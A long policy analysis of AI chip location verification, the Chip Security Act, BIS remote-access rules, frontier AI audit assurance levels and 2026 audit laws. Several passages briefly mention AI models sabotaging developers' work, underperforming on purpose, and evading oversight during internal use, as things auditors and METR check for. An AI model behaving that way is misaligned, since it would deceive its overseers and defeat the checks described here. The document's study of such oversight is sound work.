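The published cost estimates are small by the standards of the chip industry. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a scheme aimed only at smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Later estimates are higher because they include a full network of landmark servers. They put the firmware, the chip's built-in software, at under $1 million, and add 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. All these figures come from IAPS, which favours the idea. AI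 Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and quotes James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who expects the firmware update to be modest work. None of the estimates includes the cost of investigating chips that fail to respond.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the bill as introduced. Advanced AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The Commerce Department would also have to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security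 Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The bill calls for location verification by techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, and does not prescribe the delay method. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* says that exporters could also choose periodic physical inspections, but that most of the monitoring will probably use location technology, which GeoComply sells. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (December 2026) described the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. An exporter might therefore be able to comply without measuring signal delays.

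As introduced, the bill gave the industry 180 days from enactment. Critics called this unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Petrie, who now works at the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk organisation, replied that NVIDIA's processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS thought a full rollout could take as little as six months, so even the fastest rollout would take up all 180 days.

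Supporters also say that the bill forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. But the wording that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes in support only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That stops the Commerce Department from using this law to demand one, but it doesn't appear to stop a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily or Congress from requiring one in another law.

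The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its supporters then tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By 11 November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), and the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers without endorsing them. The version the House had passed contained no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

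Citing anonymous sources, Eastland reported in early December that negotiators had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final text of the defence bill with minimal changes. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. The act was then close to becoming law, but Congress still had to pass the bill.

### NVIDIA's objections and its own software

NVIDIA opposed compulsory tracking with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. NVIDIA also belonged to an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In July 2025, the trade bodies Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet asked the House committee to reconsider requirements they called "burdensome" and to review the technology before legislating. Opponents also argued that foreign customers might distrust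 tracked chips and buy from Huawei instead, which would defeat the American aim of having the world rely on American hardware.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check is not a back door, since a back door is hidden and undocumented. It says the check would need only a software update and would reveal the chip's position only to within about 50 miles. IAPS adds that its scheme would let owners make checkable claims about their chips and would not permit invasive monitoring. This describes the protocol fairly, but owners have less choice about making such claims once a law requires them.

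These replies address the engineering better than they address trust. A foreign buyer would have to install firmware from an American company subject to American law, and would struggle to find out what else that firmware did. Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of NVIDIA's chips in 2025, and Transformer reports that the bill seems to have added to their concerns. NVIDIA answered that its chips contained no kill switches or back doors.

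NVIDIA was building its own location tool. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had privately demonstrated the tool as an optional update that used its chips' confidential-computing features. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* explains that the tool would estimate a chip's position from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers.

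On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool combines communication delays with other data from the servers. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, and NVIDIA promised to physically inspect chips after delivery.

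The number of chips enrolled is strong evidence that tracking is feasible, but not that it works against a determined smuggler, because companies that install the tool willingly are the least likely to try to fool it. NVIDIA gave no start date for the new requirement and disclosed no penalties. Under this arrangement, NVIDIA also makes the chips, sells them and runs the servers that measure the delay. BIS would be relying on a company that profits from the sales under investigation, so BIS would have good reason to want some landmarks of its own.

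### Chips that never leave the data centre

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting computing time abroad, and those chips could still pass a location check. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Scott citing reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

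The Commerce Department addressed this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from a restricted country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to an estimate relayed by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The restricted countries are China, Macau and others under an American arms embargo, and a company counts as being from one of them if its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

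*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres and can apply to chips already in place. If a data centre starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold, its operator needs authorisation even if no chips have moved. Suppliers cannot protect themselves by avoiding questions. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Operators that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

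The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), firms with American headquarters are excluded if the exporter reports the transactions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for certain pre-approved entities. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

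IAPS argued in 2024 that location checks could reduce the need for broad bans and licences on whole countries. This is plausible for the five countries, since BIS imposed licences there because it feared that chips would be sent on to other countries. If the chips in a Malaysian data centre responded to a nearby landmark every day, that would be good evidence that they had stayed. But BIS can refuse a licence before a shipment leaves, whereas a location check detects a move only after it has happened, and the Chip Security Act would not require a way to disable the chips. BIS would therefore do better to make location checks a condition of the licence, perhaps with faster approval for buyers who accept them, than to drop the licence.

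Location checks cannot replace the rule on data centres, which depends on who the customer is. Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. To identify users, they recommend that exporters search corporate filings and other public records for hidden owners before a sale, and that independent auditors check whether exporters have done so. These searches can expose a front company, but they do not show who rents the chips a year later. For that, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing capacity a cloud company has supplied to each customer, a method that nobody yet uses to enforce export controls.

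It is even harder to establish what a chip is being used for. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business, and rate this check's effectiveness as low. A logistics firm that rents thousands of AI chips should attract attention, but an AI company could describe its business truthfully and still train a model that broke a rule. The location check can't help, because it gives no information about what the chip is calculating. Owners have reason to value that privacy, but it means regulators need other evidence to find out how much computing went into a model or whether anyone tested it.

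Location data might still help the regulator decide where to inspect. IAPS suggests that a large cluster of active chips in one region could indicate that someone is training a model there. If a developer had declared only one data centre, a second cluster under its name would be grounds for an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald would like accredited private auditors to do much of the follow-up, because BIS is short of staff and money. However, the United States has no system for accrediting them.

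## Grading how far an audit can be trusted

A regulator who wants to know what a company's chips are calculating, or whether anyone tested a model, will usually have to send an auditor. Two auditors can reach the same favourable verdict on very different evidence. One may have spent three weeks sending questions to a model and believed the managers about everything else, while the other spent years inside the company with the right to open any file. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, published the paper with 47 co-authors in January 2026. The same month, he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of the leading AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit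 institute* (2026).

Brundage and colleagues define an audit much as ISO/IEC does, except that the auditor may also confirm that an organisation's own statements are accurate. The definition leaves open how thoroughly the auditor must investigate. The AAL addresses this by grading the auditor's confidence in the verdict, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-4, the highest level, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

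A developer might claim, "We test every model before internal use." Outsiders can't check this by trying the public product, because the company may use a model for its own research without ever releasing it. The auditor and the company would first have to agree on what the claim means, including whether each of the many intermediate versions produced during training counts as a model, whether an engineer who tries one out overnight is "using" it, and which tests are enough.

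### Why the audit covers the whole company

Suppose the auditor confirms that the company tested its best-known model before staff used it. That finding could be correct and still give readers the wrong idea about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part as if it stood for the whole. They describe four ways to make it:

- The company has many models, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The auditor may not have seen the riskiest one.
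- Staff change the system after the test. Giving a model a new tool or loosening a filter can alter what it does, even though its weights stay the same.
- Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it inside software that chains many actions together.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves the stored weights exposed. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor approved.

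Lead auditors therefore have to look beyond the models. In our example, hardware records might reveal a training run whose model is missing from the company's list, and interviews might show that managers waive the test when a deadline is close.

A wider audit is also harder to do well. Anka Reuel, a co-author of the paper who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation at each step and makes the results less accurate. This affects judgments of danger more than checks of conduct. An auditor can check whether each model has a test report dated before its first use without predicting how any of the models will behave. To conclude that the company as a whole is safe, the auditor would also need those predictions.

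### The four levels

The costs in this table are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues, who stress that the figures are very uncertain. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with some filters off | $300,000–$600,000 | Ready in January 2026 |
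| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial view of the internals, with any safeguard removable | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Everything, including weights and training data | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Everything, plus tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

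At AAL-1, the auditor studies one system and sees little of the company beyond an organisation chart, a list of key staff, some documents and written statements from managers. The auditor takes these statements largely at face value. The audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or an obvious conflict between the company's policy and its own documents. It can't detect deliberate concealment, and it may miss an unintentional gap between what the documents describe and what staff do. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions would not call this an audit at all.

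To check the claim about internal testing, an AAL-1 auditor could read the test report for the system under review and compare its date with the day the company says staff began using the model. The auditor could then report that the documents for this model support the claim. For all the other models, the auditor would have only the managers' statements to rely on.

An AAL-2 auditor still uses the company's documents but relies mainly on direct evidence, including samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated computing power, release checklists, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests, looks for signs that a model underperformed on purpose, and checks that the model under audit is the one the company has deployed.

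Suppose the company lists 40 models, and the auditor picks 12 at random and finds that each was tested before first use. If the company had skipped the test for four of the 40, a sample of 12 would miss all four about 22% of the time. Examining 24 models would reduce that to 2%. But no sample from the list can reveal a 41st model that the company left off it. At AAL-2, auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They can therefore catch carelessness and selective reporting of results, but they could still miss a hidden training run or a sophisticated fraud.

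AAL-3 removes the need for most of that trust. The auditors may examine any system or decision, read internal messages about safety as staff send them, and run software that monitors for new deployments. They can see when a model becomes available to staff and check whether the test result came first, instead of reconstructing the order of events from records. They also do *compute accounting*, which means tracking the company's computing use and comparing it with what the company declared. A large amount of unexplained computing could be an undeclared training run.

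The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-3 rules out only undisclosed runs above an agreed size, so the developer's claim would cover not "every model" but "every model that took more than a stated number of FLOP to train". A short extra round of training that strips the safeguards from an existing model could fall below that threshold. The auditors still assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. A company could defeat the audit by compromising the equipment, colluding with others, or using chips that someone tampered with before delivery.

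At AAL-4, the auditors assume that the company will take every opportunity to cheat. Several independently chosen teams have full access to the organisation, and some of them attack the verification system to see whether it can be fooled. To check the developer's claim, they could compare the dates of the tests with signed records of which models the chips loaded, then search for machines that produce no records. They could support the claim even if the company were trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues accept that a company might still evade detection by using an entirely new method or by exploiting an unknown flaw in a long-trusted method of encryption.

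Even at AAL-4, a company could fulfil its promises by giving every model the same easy questionnaire. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own promises.

### Attestation, inspection and broken chips

Three of the methods that Brundage and colleagues list for AAL-4 involve hardware, and each makes up for a weakness in the others. Remote attestation covers only the machines that respond. Inspectors who arrive at short notice can look for machines that don't, and can interview staff before anyone has time to prepare them. Neither method would necessarily expose a chip altered to sign false reports, and the forged attestations of 2025 showed that an owner with physical access can defeat the protections on current server chips. The auditors would therefore also destructively take apart samples of the hardware to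 look for tampering.

The number of chips to destroy depends on the smallest share of altered chips the auditors want to detect. If 1% of the chips in a large data centre were altered, the auditors would have to open about 300, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If 0.1% were altered, they would have to open about 3,000. These figures assume that an examiner always recognises an altered chip, which may be optimistic. Destructive testing is therefore better at exposing widespread tampering than a few rigged servers, so it would be more useful against secret training, which takes many chips, than against secret use of a finished model, which may need only one server.

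Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and hardware is only part of the reason. Auditors also need to know that nothing important is missing from what they see. An employee can quickly switch off a safety feature or leave with a model's weights on a USB stick, and either act could matter enormously yet leave very little trace. Compute accounting would help auditors find large omissions, and the paper proposes paying rewards to whistleblowers who report small ones.

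Secrecy is another obstacle, as it is in arms control. The information that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. Companies could vet the auditors and show each of them only part of this information. They might eventually use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about data without revealing the data, but these still take too much computing to be practical on a large scale.

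An audit at these levels must also stay accurate as the company changes. Auditors could work permanently inside the company, as American supervisors do at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. They could also install a data diode, a one-way connection that lets a small, agreed amount of information out of a data centre but lets no commands in.

In January 2026, the only tests Brundage and colleagues could cite that kept both the model and the questions secret used small experimental models. Companies have since run much larger models on sealed, linked GPUs, but to measure speed rather than to conduct audits. For the near term, the paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 for those closest to the state of the art, though neither level would satisfy a government that suspected a rival of cheating.

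### Do paid auditors please their clients?

Deep access is of little use if the auditor does not want to find problems. Organisations that assess AI are funded mainly by philanthropy and payments from AI companies. They also depend on those companies for access to the next model, so even an assessor that charges nothing has a reason to avoid offending them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that assessors may own shares in a company they assess or hope to work there later. They say research on financial auditing shows that such incentives systematically bias findings in favour of management.

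The best-known example is Enron, the American energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop its accounting fraud. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues point out that Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design, and that its staff had good reasons to keep the client happy. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 reduced such conflicts between consulting and auditing. But auditors continued to depend on their clients, and official inspectors have repeatedly criticised them for following procedures at the risk of missing larger problems. The objection to paid auditors is therefore strong, and banning consulting answers only part of it.

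Brundage and colleagues also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the aviation regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. This is strong evidence against letting companies check themselves. It is weaker evidence against outside auditors, who may want to keep a client but are not its employees.

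Consumer products are a more encouraging example, because certification there evidently has some value even when the manufacturer pays for it. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an independent testing organisation, to certify their goods, and its mark appears on 22 billion products a year. In the European Union, an accredited outside body must review certain high-risk products, and the authorities make spot checks and can order recalls.

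But AI auditors would work in conditions closer to Andersen's than to UL's. A product tester has many customers and can survive losing one, whereas an AI auditor would have only a few frontier developers as potential clients. Rules in other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below those limits. Consumers also find out when a kettle catches fire, but outsiders might never learn that a company had skipped its test on an internal model, so an auditor who overlooked the lapse would run little risk of exposure.

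### Payment, independence and supervision

An auditor's fee should not depend on the verdict. Brundage and colleagues don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose future work after a harsh report. They therefore discuss having the money come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the whole industry, or businesses that use AI in high-risk work. At AAL-3, they would require somebody other than the audited company to pay. They don't choose between these options, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

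Insurers have the clearest interest in an accurate answer, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie describe an old precedent from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs responded to a fatal boiler explosion in 1865 by founding an association that both inspected and insured boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of Germany's technical inspection bodies. But this approach depends on insurers agreeing to cover the risk, and some are starting to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. A levy would avoid that problem, but the company could still look for a lenient auditor unless somebody else chose the auditor.

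The paper also calls for cooling-off periods before people can move between a developer and an audit of that developer. This would be difficult in a field with perhaps a few hundred full-time specialists, so where a long period would exclude too many of them, recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

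The proposed accreditation programme would begin with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add specialities such as biosecurity or information security. The programme would also accredit organisations, based on their qualified staff and quality-control systems. People without accreditation could help with limited tasks, which would let university researchers gain experience and enlarge the pool of auditors.

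Accreditation shows that an auditor is competent, but somebody also has to check the auditor's work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors; she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Brundage and colleagues would give this role to their proposed "auditor of auditors", the nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would set standards for audits, inspect them, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. One way to inspect an audit would be to give a different auditor the same access and compare their conclusions. A government would have the final say on the standards. The body could pay more than government salaries to compete with AI companies for staff. To prevent capture, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI industry and the auditing profession, and several governments could share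 the power to appoint and remove them.

The American record suggests that such a body would help but not solve the problem, since the PCAOB's own inspections produced the criticisms of financial auditors after Sarbanes–Oxley. The body could expose weak audits and punish the worst auditors, but auditors would still want to keep their clients. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

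Some of the people behind the proposal stand to gain from it. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and of the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the insurer and employees of leading AI companies help fund AVERI. These interests are a good reason to give outsiders a large share of the seats on the supervisory board, though they don't make the proposal wrong.

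### Audits and pilots in 2026

The starting point for 2026 was a 2025 review by the nonprofit METR of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR examined the evidence and read an unredacted version of the report, so it could tell the public whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

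METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessment in 2026, one in February and March and another from August to October. It also lists evaluations of two new models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both in partnership with the developers. It gives no AAL for any of this work. By the AAL criteria, a short evaluation of one model would reach AAL-1 at most. METR now also recommends analysing whether a developer's internal AI agents could do serious harm without being caught. This requires auditors to examine how a company supervises its own use of AI, which is a step towards AAL-2.

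According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), three Google DeepMind researchers described a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The researchers expected this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. But an evaluator whose prompts are secret may still know nothing about the company's other models, so secrecy alone would not raise an audit to a higher level.

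In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage explained that the institute hoped to run pilot audits that would show others how to begin, but did not mainly intend to be an auditor.

Demand for such work has grown. NPR reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents with their systems, and that six companies had pledged at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That description would cover both an evaluator with three weeks of access to one model and a team with years of access to the whole company.

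## Audit duties in law and in company pledges

The White House pledge is one of five arrangements from 2026 under which outsiders check the largest AI developers, or soon will. Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits that summer. The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host outside evaluators. Only Illinois will require developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. None of the five calls for evidence from hardware, so these outsiders depend on documents and access that the company provides, voluntarily or under a legal order.

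| | Who is checked | Who checks | With what access | Who sees the result | What follows from failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | The committee sees to repairs; no penalty |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Developers with a very large model and revenue above $500 million | A third party that the developer hires | All materials reasonably necessary | The public and state officials, with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
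| California (SB 813, AB 1405) | No developer has to be | Designated or registered auditors | Not specified, but auditors must report gaps | The audited company | Auditors can lose their status |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents, the model and its source code | The Commission | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal of the model |
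| Company pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators based in the company | Agreed with the company | Agreed with the company | No legal penalty |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite the title, it concerns the AI models that companies are building now. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

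1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
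4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The external auditor checks only whether the company's controls do what the company intended, so a weak control that worked as designed would pass. Mondaq notes that the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence, no testing methods and no duty to publish. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that it creates no common auditor appointed by the government.

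The board committee can question managers, which gives the company some internal accountability. But directors also want the company to make money, and Mondaq notes that a company may have enormous financial reasons to release a model while tests still show unresolved risks. The Accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious finding, and nobody outside the company has a right to be told about one. The agreement has no legal force and no federal agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

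Mondaq also gives the best argument for such loose wording, which is that a general requirement for effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. The Accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later.

The administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce a process for introducing the internal controls by that date. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then. Neither that article nor CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)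 names an auditor for any of the six companies.

The companies will hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls the auditors are supposed to examine. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. If the Forum writes those standards, the companies under audit will strongly influence what counts as passing.

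The federal government has a separate, voluntary process for reviewing the models themselves. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the June 2026 order that set it up, which covers certain frontier models before release. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring say it will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, or by around the start of February 2027. That report would be a natural place to recommend making audits compulsory.

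### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York had already passed laws on safety and transparency, and Illinois borrowed many of its core obligations from them, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

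The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes an audit duty on each "large frontier developer". This is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training, and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028 it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

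The auditor therefore judges the company largely against its own framework, so a company that promises little has fewer commitments to break. The Act limits this problem by requiring every framework to cover ten subjects. For example, the developer must explain how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. If a developer wrote "we test every model before internal use" into its framework, it would have to keep that promise and the auditor would have to check it.

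The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits protect trade secrets, but they would make it harder for anyone to re-examine the auditor's conclusions later. The Act sets no assurance level. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but people are still writing those for frontier AI.

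Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Even if these officials ask for the report, the developer may give them a redacted version. The Act exempts any unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to receive some, but it gives officials no clear right to demand one. An official who doubted a redaction would have little information beyond the developer's stated reason for it.

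Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's main penalties. A company can be fined for skipping the audit, for breaking its own framework, or for making materially false statements about following it. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Since $1 million is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the audit duty applies, a bad public report would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

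The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028. A developer may eventually be able to comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if Illinois judges it equivalent. The Accord would not qualify as it stands, because the federal rules would have to include incident reporting as well as audits.

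### California's rules for auditors

California has started by regulating auditors, without obliging developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills to do this in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The designation is a form of accreditation for auditors whom the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. The agency must also create procedures for suspending an organisation, for instance over conflicts of interest or false statements in its audit reports.

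Under earlier versions of SB 813, developers who volunteered for certification could have used the certificate as a defence against liability if a certified model caused injury or damage. Legislators later weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit is relevant to such a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. The change was probably wise, because a lenient certifier could otherwise have sold protection from lawsuits, but it also removed much of the incentive to have an audit.

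The second law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with state law must register first. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company days after finishing a favourable report.

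Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the audited company, and neither has to publish it. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. A company that refused to show its logs would therefore get a report recording the refusal, but could keep that report private. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants can meet many of these requirements by following their own profession's rules.

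Neither the criteria nor the registry was due by December 2026. Once both exist, California will have a list of auditors and a way to discipline them. Illinois needs auditors from 2028, but its Act sets only general requirements for their competence and independence.

### The European Commission's powers

In the European Union, a public authority, the European Commission, can check compliance itself. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Providers must keep technical documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

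The Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these don't settle whether the provider has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. They can ask for access to the model through a programming interface or for access to its source code. The Commission can also call on the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore at least €15 million, more than ten times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

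This largely avoids the problem of auditors who depend on their clients, since the provider doesn't choose the inspector. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate every model each year, so a company with orderly documents and no known incidents might never be inspected. In December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, which is little time to complete an investigation.

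### Evaluators inside the companies

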